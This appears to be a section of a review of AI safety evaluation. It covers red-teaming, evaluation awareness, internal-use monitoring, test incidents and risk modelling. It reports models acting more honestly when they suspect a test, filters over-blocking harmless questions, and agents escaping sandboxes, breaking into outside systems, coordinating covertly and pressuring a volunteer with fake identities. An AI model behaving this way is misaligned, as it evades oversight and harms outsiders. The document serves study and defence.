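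The next step is to compare the model's help with what an attacker could get from a web search or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Scale AI gave six models 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse. The most compliant, an open-weight model, gave usable offensive help on 44% of them. The leading closed models all did so on less than 16%, and the best two on less than 1%. If an open-weight model gives the same answer just as readily, a closed model's failure adds little risk, though it is still worth recording.

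The severity of a finding depends on both the request and the answer. Oathout and colleagues consider what the user would still have to supply. Someone given an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while someone given working code only needs the target. They rate a working tool for finding security flaws as medium if the user asked to check their own code, and critical if the user named a target. They also score whole conversations, because three answers that each look harmless can together give the user a weapon.

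The last step is to fix the failure and keep it as a regression test, which the developer repeats on every later version. SecureBio used its screening task this way on OpenAI's updated variant. Repeating only the exact wording that once succeeded isn't enough, because a developer can block those words without fixing the weakness. Anthropic has language models write variations on each reported jailbreak and trains its filters on them. When it did this with the earlier half of about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, attacks from the later half succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. Building the new filter took under an hour, although deploying one can take days.

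The same training raised the share of harmless questions the filter blocked from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions. A regression test made only of attacks would not have shown this increase. Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They write each topic in four versions and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Unnecessary refusals matter particularly in cybersecurity, where most people who ask for help are developers, students and defenders. A model that won't explain how a common network tool works slows them down, while an attacker can use a more permissive model.

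### When a search finds nothing

Red-teaming drew heavy criticism when companies and regulators first adopted it widely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) surveyed industry cases and research and found significant disagreement about what the term meant. It argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater", and it provided a bank of questions to guide how teams plan and report the work. The worry was reasonable, because a company could hire ten people for an afternoon, announce that experts had red-teamed its model, and reassure the public without giving it any useful information.

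Some evaluators now publish much of what was missing. Anthropic gave the number of participants, the hours they needed and the rule for success. FAR.AI published its scoring rules, its judge's error rates and its cost formula. Oathout and colleagues want evaluators to write down the list of harms and the scoring rules before testing starts. But Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal, and outsiders can't inspect Gray Swan's private items. Both have good security reasons, but readers have to trust that they chose the right attacks.

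When red-teamers record the scope and effort of a search, finding nothing can be some evidence of safety. FAR.AI's failure to break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence that someone with the same toolkit and a few hundred dollars would also fail. It is weak evidence that a state, or an attacker who adapts to each response, would fail. An exploratory search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence, because nobody knows what share of the possible failures it covered.

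Anthropic's experience suggests that an unsuccessful search for jailbreaks is limited evidence that none exist. In an early study, 405 invited people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a model protected by filters, and none found a universal jailbreak. In a later public challenge, which used different filters and questions, four attackers succeeded.

In its case for release, Anthropic expected effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, and argued that such limited availability would interrupt anyone who needed weeks or months of help. That argument depends on Anthropic learning about new jailbreaks quickly. If nobody claims a reward for reporting one, the safeguards may be strong, too few people may be trying, or someone else may be paying more. Anthropic therefore planned to track how many people were attacking its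 filters and to monitor black markets for jailbreaks.

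## Testing under the conditions of use

Ordinary users can come to harm even though, unlike red-teamers, they aren't trying to make a product fail. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the example of an innocent but risky request, in which someone asks for the right dose of a drug. A correct answer might still hurt a user who forgot to mention a kidney disease, while a nurse might catch a wrong answer. Evaluators therefore often need to test the whole system, including the model's instructions, tools and permissions, the people who use it and whoever monitors it.

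### One model in two medical settings

In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied an assistant built on GPT-4o. The assistant read clinicians' notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red light. Red meant the clinician should deal with a problem before going on. The study covered 39,849 visits, and doctors who reviewed a sample of them found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

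Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested GPT-4o and two other models with 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read a medical scenario, then said what might be wrong and where they would seek care. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would. Participants often gave the models incomplete information or didn't pick out the right suggestion from several.

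A health ministry could reasonably accept GPT-4o as a second check on clinicians and reject it as a replacement for a nurse's telephone line. The studies measured different outcomes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the setting, but the two systems have little in common except the model.

| Part of the system | Assistant in the clinic | Chatbot for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Look for errors in a clinician's notes | Answer whatever the user asks |
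| Information | Symptoms, history and examination findings | What the user thinks to mention |
| Permissions | Show a warning | Advise the patient directly |
| User | A clinician who can reject the advice | Someone who may not recognise a bad answer |
| Monitoring | The clinic can check records and call the patient | The developer rarely learns what happened next |

A change to any row could change the verdict. Suppose the model makes a dangerous suggestion in 1 of 500 visits and clinicians catch nine in ten of them, so patients face one dangerous suggestion in 5,000 visits. If the clinic lets the same model send prescriptions itself, patients face one in 500 visits. The rate would also rise if clinicians came to trust the assistant and stopped checking it, and a test of the model alone could not detect that increase.

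Developers' own results depend on which parts of the system they test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models. Safety instructions on claude.ai, the company's chat service, improved its responses. The weaker result applies to businesses that build on the model without those instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, but this doesn't show how often it would refuse them with those safeguards in place.

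### From scenarios to live use

Evaluators can start with realistic scenarios, in which they give the system its real instructions and tools and let an actor or another model play the user. This is cheap and puts nobody at risk, but evaluators can easily make the simulated user too helpful. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not predict the failures of real participants.

Evaluators can replay past conversations instead of inventing users. In December 2025, OpenAI described tests that take ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last reply and have a new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replies for unwanted behaviour. The tests revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information, a problem nobody had thought to look for. OpenAI traced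 this to a training bug that had rewarded superficial use of the browser.

A replay can show how a new model answers real requests, but it can't show how users would respond to those answers. If the second message had contained different advice, the user might never have written the third. Replays also miss new kinds of use. To run them, a company needs users' permission and good privacy controls, and it needs existing users, which a hospital about to introduce its first assistant doesn't have.

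Trials with real users can answer some of these questions. The clinic study, for example, measured errors in actual care, though OpenAI helped run it and the product was its own. The study also showed that introducing the tool well mattered. Clinicians left many red warnings unresolved at first, but did so less often after Penda coached them. An evaluator who tested only the early weeks would have measured a less effective system, and a clinic that bought the software without the coaching might not get the published benefit.

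The US standards agency NIST launched its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) in 2024 to compare results from three levels of testing. Evaluators test an application directly, red-teamers attack the same application, and then people try it in something like regular use. The pilot used harmless stand-ins for sensitive applications. One assistant had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, much as a bank's assistant must discuss an account without revealing someone else's details. Stand-ins let evaluators try out methods safely, but success on them is only weak evidence that a similar assistant would protect bank records.

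In a staged release, the developer first gives a system to a few users and expands access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes between February and November 2019, and reported at the end that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution was reasonable, but GPT-2 was too weak for the result to be much evidence about today's models. Developers can also vary access by user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model that everyone can use as Fable, with strong cyber and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use it as Mythos.

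A small first stage can miss rare harms. If something goes badly wrong in one conversation in 100,000, a stage with 50,000 conversations has only a 39% chance of including at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 conversations, and someone would still have to notice the case. A product with ten million conversations a day would produce about 100 such cases daily. Developers also need to decide in advance what would stop the expansion, since users may seem happy with a harmful system, as they did in OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

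Monitoring after release can find harms that are too rare or too slow to appear in any trial. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that was more than a million people a week. This figure describes users, so no test of the model could have produced it, but evaluators can use it to choose which conversations to test next.

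Rare events are hard to monitor accurately. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the users in danger and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, 150 of whom are in danger, it flags about 142 correctly and almost 1,000 by mistake, so only about one flag in eight is correct. That accuracy may be good enough for showing someone a crisis line, but not for calling the police. Monitoring also comes too late to prevent the first harm, and it doesn't cover people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

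### When a model recognises the test

Testing a model before release is based on the assumption that it will behave the same way in use. But a model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In the international report from February 2026, Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

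The simplest measure is how often a model mentions being tested in its answer or written reasoning, but this misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words. A second approach is to measure how well models tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) does this with transcripts of both, and also measures how recognisable each benchmark is. It adjusts for which models wrote the transcripts, since a model might otherwise separate the two sets by writing style alone.

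Researchers can also look inside a model by training a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, on its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that such probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. Given one random prompt of each kind, the probe at the best layer rated the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that information about the difference exists inside the model, but not that the model uses it.

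In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also tries to measure how the model behaves in use. Its automated behavioural audit puts the model through many scenarios designed to reveal misbehaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

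A score of 6 requires evidence that connects the awareness to a specific choice or action. Scores from 2 to 5 cover weak evidence, or awareness that did not affect what the model did. The 43% is therefore not the share of ordinary conversations in which Mythos 5.2 suspects a test. It is also not the share of audit transcripts in which the model had any suspicion, and that share could be higher. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a figure of about 29% for Claude Mythos Preview, but the two figures can't be compared, because it describes the 29% as the share of transcripts in which that model privately considered that it might be in a test.

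cheema accepts that Anthropic has made a serious effort to measure awareness but argues that the card gives almost no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour, in direction or size. This criticism seems right. The scoring scale implies that awareness affected some choice in 43% of transcripts, but the choice could be as minor as a remark that a company name looks invented, or as important as a decision not to sabotage something. A reader can't tell from the percentage how far to discount the rest of the audit.

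*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some outside evidence about the effect. peralice gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and it covers only one task, with an unusually blunt hint. Still, the results suggest that awareness of being tested can make the newer model look considerably more honest.

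Test awareness doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, researchers found the internal activity associated with test awareness in several open-weight models, then increased or decreased it. The effect on safety differed between models in both size and direction. One possible reason is that a model might help with a harmful request more readily if it concludes that nobody will really be hurt.

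If awareness does hide misbehaviour, some arithmetic puts a limit on how much. Let *a* be the share of runs in which awareness affects the model, *t* its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and *u* its rate in the rest. The audit then observes

observed rate = *at* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

If *a* is 43%, *t* is 7% and *u* is 34%, the audit would report about 22%, understating the rate in real use by about a third. Since *t* can't be negative, *u* is at most 1/(1 − *a*) times the observed rate, or about 1.75 times when *a* is 43%.

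That limit is fairly reassuring, but it holds only if the judge detects all the awareness that matters and the affected scenarios are otherwise like the rest. The second condition is doubtful because the Institute for Security and Technology reports that Mythos Preview's awareness spiked in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of AI, such as those about resisting shutdown. If awareness affected 95% of the runs in one such scenario, the true rate there could be 20 times the observed rate. Developers should report awareness separately for each kind of scenario.

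### More realistic tests, or more consistent models

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. Replayed conversations are hard to recognise as tests because the requests come from real users. Ivanov reports that LURE, a set of tests for scheming, was indistinguishable from production data. A benchmark that scores how recognisable other tests are can help evaluators find and replace the most obvious ones. But a realistic test of whether a model would leak a company's secrets has to portray the company convincingly, and newer models may detect flaws that earlier models missed.

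Developers could instead try to train models not to notice tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes an experiment that removed examples mentioning tests from the training data, but the model still mentioned tests more often as a short training run progressed. Training a model not to mention tests could also make things worse, because the model might still recognise them and evaluators would lose the easiest way to find out.

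Another aim is evaluation invariance, cheema's term for a model behaving the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this in the document that sets out Claude's intended values. The document allows Claude to say that it suspects a test but advises it to act as if the consequences may be real. Ivanov similarly considers it an acceptable by-product if a model suspects a test during real use, provided that it can't tell tests from real use.

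Invariance in behaviour is easier to check than awareness of being tested. An evaluator can run each scenario with and without a hint that it is a test, or suppress the internal activity associated with awareness, then compare the results. Anthropic suppressed this activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that some misbehaviour became more common. Reporting such comparisons for Mythos 5.2 would answer much of cheema's criticism. However, a consistent model can still behave badly. On peralice's task, Fable 5.1 was much more consistent than Fable 5.2 but cheated more.

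### Use inside the developer

A developer's staff often use a model for weeks or months before the public can. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that tests timed for public release miss three dangers. Someone might steal the model, employees might secretly misuse it, or the model might pursue goals of its own during training or internal work. METR still considers testing before release necessary. It wants developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, no later than the start of widespread internal use, and to forecast the abilities of models they haven't trained yet.

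METR's argument looks stronger after 2026. A model that OpenAI never intended to release was the main cause of its most serious testing incident. Anthropic's August risk report describes a review before internal deployment and monitoring of internal use. METR also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and dates its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the launch (METR, 2026). That was early enough to inform the public release, but a review of internal use has to happen before staff start giving the model important work.

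Monitoring internal use can reveal behaviour that no test covered. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started other agents with permission checks off. It sometimes overstated what a user had authorised. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate aim. A rate below 0.01% could still mean nearly 10,000 cases in 100 million completions, and it includes only the cases that the monitor caught.

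### Tests that harmed outsiders

Realistic tests of powerful agents can be dangerous. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, largely to find answers to their test. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left messages for one another on a shared server and divided up the work. Some questioned in their reasoning whether they had permission but carried on.

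OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for similar cases, and it uncovered the attacks by Claude models on real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of its models responded to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected the same but then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An internal research model stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that three isolated cases can't establish a trend, but they show that a model can cause real damage by wrongly concluding that it is in a test.

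The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs with open internet access, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Impossible or apparently impossible tasks contributed to several incidents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its evaluation. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the shared server during the incident. Some of the AI Security Institute's agents had faulty instructions that made the task seem unsolvable within the rules, and some of Anthropic's couldn't reach their intended target. A test without a solution can therefore measure how far a model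 will go when it is stuck, even if the evaluator meant to measure only its skill.

Late detection made matters worse. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' messages and internet use in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know what the messages meant. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it didn't find them until July. The AI Security Institute stopped its runs within an hour of an alert, but the alert came from general security software because nothing was monitoring the evaluation itself.

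Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the precautions it now requires of anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
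- State what the model may and may not do as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which might be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also built a filter that blocks suspected escape attempts before they take effect. OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly, restricting access to model weights and spending more on monitoring models' reasoning. The AI Security Institute now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. In its September system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had used a flaw in an external tester's environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

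OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company's production guardrails would have caught the behaviour, and Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the actions. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about what a customer's agent would do, but strong evidence that removing safeguards to measure a model's abilities is dangerous. Evaluators still need to remove them for that purpose.

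The precautions also affect what a test can measure. A model that stays within limits when its instructions state them might not do so when a customer forgets to include them. Evaluators can study this safely by simulating the outside world. Anthropic did this with a model it had deliberately trained on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, and used another model to invent the result of every action. The trained model attacked simulated companies, while publicly available models that Anthropic ran in the same simulations misbehaved less. However, a simulation gives a model more chances to notice that it is being tested.

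## From test results to a judgement of risk

After testing, a developer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Most test results are rates, such as the share of harmful requests that a model answers. To estimate harm from a rate, an evaluator needs to know how far off the rate could be, how often the situation will arise in use, and how much damage a failure does.

### What a clean test allows

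Suppose a model refuses all of *n* independent harmful requests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, so statisticians take 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the model refuses all of 3,000 requests, the bound is 0.1%.

A popular product might handle a billion conversations a year. If one in 100,000 contains a request of the relevant kind, the model will receive 10,000 such requests, and a failure rate of 0.1% would mean ten failures a year. The true rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out ten failures. Lowering the bound to one failure a year would take 30,000 trials without a failure.

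The trials also have to be independent. An evaluator who runs each of 100 prompts 30 times collects 3,000 answers but has tested only 100 prompts. Even if none of the answers is a failure, the model could still fail reliably on up to about 3% of prompts like these.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a harm can look improbable or likely depending on which event the probability describes. If a model fails on one relevant request in 100,000, the risk per request is tiny, but the chance of at least one failure among 10,000 requests in a year is almost 10%. The paper also treats the choice of bound as a question of caution. A regulator can use the upper bound, which deliberately overestimates the risk, or the lower bound, which avoids unnecessary requirements. If the model never fails in testing, the lower bound is zero regardless of the number of trials,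 so it is a poor basis for decisions about severe harms.

These calculations all assume that real requests resemble the test requests. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model answering 60% of a standard set of security questions correctly will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from the set.

An attacker who adapts can break the assumption completely. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 3,000 random wordings has a 74% chance of including none of these. If users also chose wordings at random, 10,000 requests would produce about one failure, which is within the bound of ten. But if someone posts a working wording online and a tenth of the requests then use it, there will be about 1,000 failures. Against attackers, how hard it is to find a way past the safeguards is a better measure than the bound.

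### Forecasting rare failures

Even without attackers, a developer can't run a billion test conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to predict rare failures from a small test. The method relies on variation in a model's answers to the same query. One query might produce a harmful answer once in a million tries and another once in a thousand. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. An evaluator who recorded one answer to each query would probably see two refusals and miss the difference.

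The more queries people send, the higher the elicitation probability of the worst one is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this increase is often regular enough to extrapolate. If the probability is 10 to the power −*k*, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies *k* by roughly the same fraction. For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million (*k* = 6) and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (*k* = 4). Each tenfold increase then multiplies *k* by two-thirds, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. Their method fits this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

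Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models, using queries for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query has a high probability.

Developers can use a forecast that could be wrong by a factor of ten to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to determine whether to expect three failures or thirty. The experiments extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most, far less than a forecast for a billion conversations would require. Most of them also tracked the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words.

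The test queries and the later ones came from the same source, so an adaptive attacker would invalidate the forecast as easily as the simple bound. For ordinary use, a developer can reduce the mismatch between test queries and later ones by drawing the test from past conversations and updating the forecast as new ones arrive.

### How often the situation arises

The example of a billion conversations assumed that one in 100,000 was relevant, but this figure differs greatly between harms. Yu and colleagues propose adjusting for it:

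expected harmful answers per query = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku come from AIR-Bench, and the prevalence estimates come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of all queries | Harmful answers per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
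| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

These figures follow the paper's appendix. The table in the main text swaps the refusal rates and results for the last two categories. It lists harmful answers about violence as 1.15% of all queries, which is impossible if only 0.79% of queries concern violence. The inputs printed in that table would give about 0.15% for violence and 0.90% for sexual content, but the table lists 1.15% and 0.12%.

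In the corrected figures, two similar refusal rates correspond to an almost tenfold difference in exposure. Yu and colleagues write that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models, which is true within a category but not always for the total. Across these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85.1% of requests on average and the smaller Llama 3 model refuses 82.9%. Given the prevalence figures from Yu and colleagues, Opus would give about 20,000 harmful answers per million queries and Llama about 13,700, because Llama refuses a larger share of requests for sexual content, by far the most common category.

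This doesn't mean Llama is safer, since the formula gives an erotic story the same weight as instructions for self-harm. The estimates are also rough. WildChat's users may not be typical, and AIR-Bench's prompts may differ from what people really ask. AIR-Bench's refusal rate also leaves out ambiguous answers, so the formula counts them as harmful.

Yu and colleagues also considered the number of users and the severity of the harm when they tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental health scenarios. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The estimated potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, mainly because Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of the relevant use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A parent choosing a chatbot needs the failure rate, but a health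 agency needs the estimate of total harm to decide which company to approach first.

### From failures to dollars

Yu and colleagues also work out the financial loss a failure could cause. They estimate how much a hypothetical platform with 1,000 daily users, each sending ten queries a day, might owe for reproducing copyrighted text.

| Factor | Estimate | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 million | 3.65 million queries |
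| Share that try to get copyrighted text with a jailbreak | 1% | 36,500 attempts |
| Share of attempts that succeed (GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench) | 0.6% | 219 infringing answers |
| Share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit or payment | 0.2% | 0.44 claims |
| Typical award | $31,591 | About $14,000 a year |

Yu and colleagues round each factor to a whole or half power of ten and report a liability on the order of $10,000. This is an average over many years. With 0.44 claims a year, the platform would pay nothing in about two years out of three.

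Several inputs are weak. The 1% is the share of WildChat queries that match known jailbreaks on any subject, because no figure exists for copyright alone. If only one jailbreak in 20 seeks copyrighted text, the liability falls to about $700. The 0.2% comes from comparing US copyright lawsuits with takedown notices, but a publisher who can find copied text on a public website would rarely see a private chat.

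Using the typical award, by contrast, makes the estimate too low. The typical award is the midpoint of past awards on a logarithmic scale, and a few enormous awards make the average much higher. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the spread that Yu and colleagues report implies an average of about $400,000 and an annual liability of about $180,000. They chose a typical award on purpose and offer the calculation only as an illustration. A lawyer can still use it to see which figures to look for first. Halving the benchmark failure rate would change the estimate much less than finding out how many jailbreaks concern copyright.

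### Modelling a whole attack

Researchers at SaferAI and elsewhere have built more detailed models of this kind. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general approach, which they intend for all four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to consider. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable state hackers. For each scenario, they calculate

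expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

One way to estimate an attack's chance of success is to divide the attack into necessary steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The estimate is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier steps worked.

Suppose 20 gangs each attack ten hospitals a year, and each attack has three steps with success rates of 50%, 40% and 50%, so one attack in ten succeeds. If each success costs $2 million, the expected damage is $40 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of gangs to 25, each gang's attacks to 12 a year, and the success rates to 60%, 50% and 60%. The expected damage rises to $108 million a year, 2.7 times as much, although no single factor rose by more than a quarter.

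Murray and colleagues based their starting figures mostly on reports from before attackers used AI widely. They then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each gave about 50 estimates with upper and lower limits, discussed them with the others and revised them. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts.

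To reflect the uncertainty in the final estimate, a program draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times, drawing on different experts. The result is a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed, and none was consistently the most important. Murray and colleagues estimated much larger increases for a model that could solve every benchmark task. AI has improved greatly since then, so their figures for late 2025 no longer describe current models.

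In the other two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the reduction is a product of the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the starting figures had, with less room for very large losses, and this lowered the averages.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. For the scenario that both groups assessed, the humans' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

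Their models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's abilities. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), separates attackers' chance of getting access from their chance of succeeding once they have it. Results from attacks on safeguards could inform the estimate of access. For example, if AI raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 18%, but safeguards keep nine in ten attackers from using it, the average chance across all attackers is 10.8%.

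### Are the numbers worth having?

*Quantitative AI risk assessment* uses the history of nuclear power to support the case for numerical risk estimates. US regulators published the first systematic estimate of reactor accident risk in 1975. Critics attacked it, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But engineers had to write down their assumptions for the study, and it found that apparently minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with such events.

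AI researchers have much less data for estimating risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that records of cyber incidents often don't show whether the attackers used AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, researchers will also find it harder to establish how much damage attackers would do without it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control and that discrimination is hard to quantify. It also warns that simplified risk scores can end discussion too early.

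The way a risk model combines its factors can also create false confidence. Suppose each of five factors could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result could typically be wrong by a factor of about five. If all the errors are in the same direction, it could be wrong by a factor of 32. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. For example, AI that writes better malicious code might help with several steps of an attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by the same lead authors, proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each factor's probability depends on the factors connected to it. These networks can represent such links, but experts then have to estimate the links as well, and ten factors have 45 possible pairs.

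A critic in the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues for asking experts directly for the total damage, because they can take into account effects that a fixed formula leaves out. For example, attackers may multiply if attacks become profitable, defenders may spend more as losses rise, and the easiest targets may run out. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier and that, when asked for a total, each may have a different scenario in mind. It concedes that it hasn't compared the two approaches, but it would like to use one to check the other.

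Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, tried both. A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself, and they studied worms that destroy data. They estimate that the two most famous, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage in 2017. The main obstacle to building one is developing an exploit that works on widely used software without any action by the user. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters on what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit within three months.

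The step-by-step model gave $1–10 billion of extra expected damage a year if anyone could download the AI without safeguards. Direct estimates implied that the new ability would make the risk three to five times as high. The two approaches agree on the rough size of the risk, which is some evidence that the step-by-step model didn't leave out a very large factor. But each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and the same people gave both kinds of estimate, so both could contain the same mistake.

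Such a wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would prevent a tenth of the extra damage. It would save between $100 million and $1 billion a year, so it is worth buying at either end of the range. If the extra damage could be anywhere between $1 million and $1 billion, the estimate wouldn't show whether to buy it, and a developer who quoted only the midpoint would hide that. Where researchers have no harm data, they can still write out the steps and identify what they would need to know, without multiplying guesses to get a total.

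### Thresholds for ability and for risk

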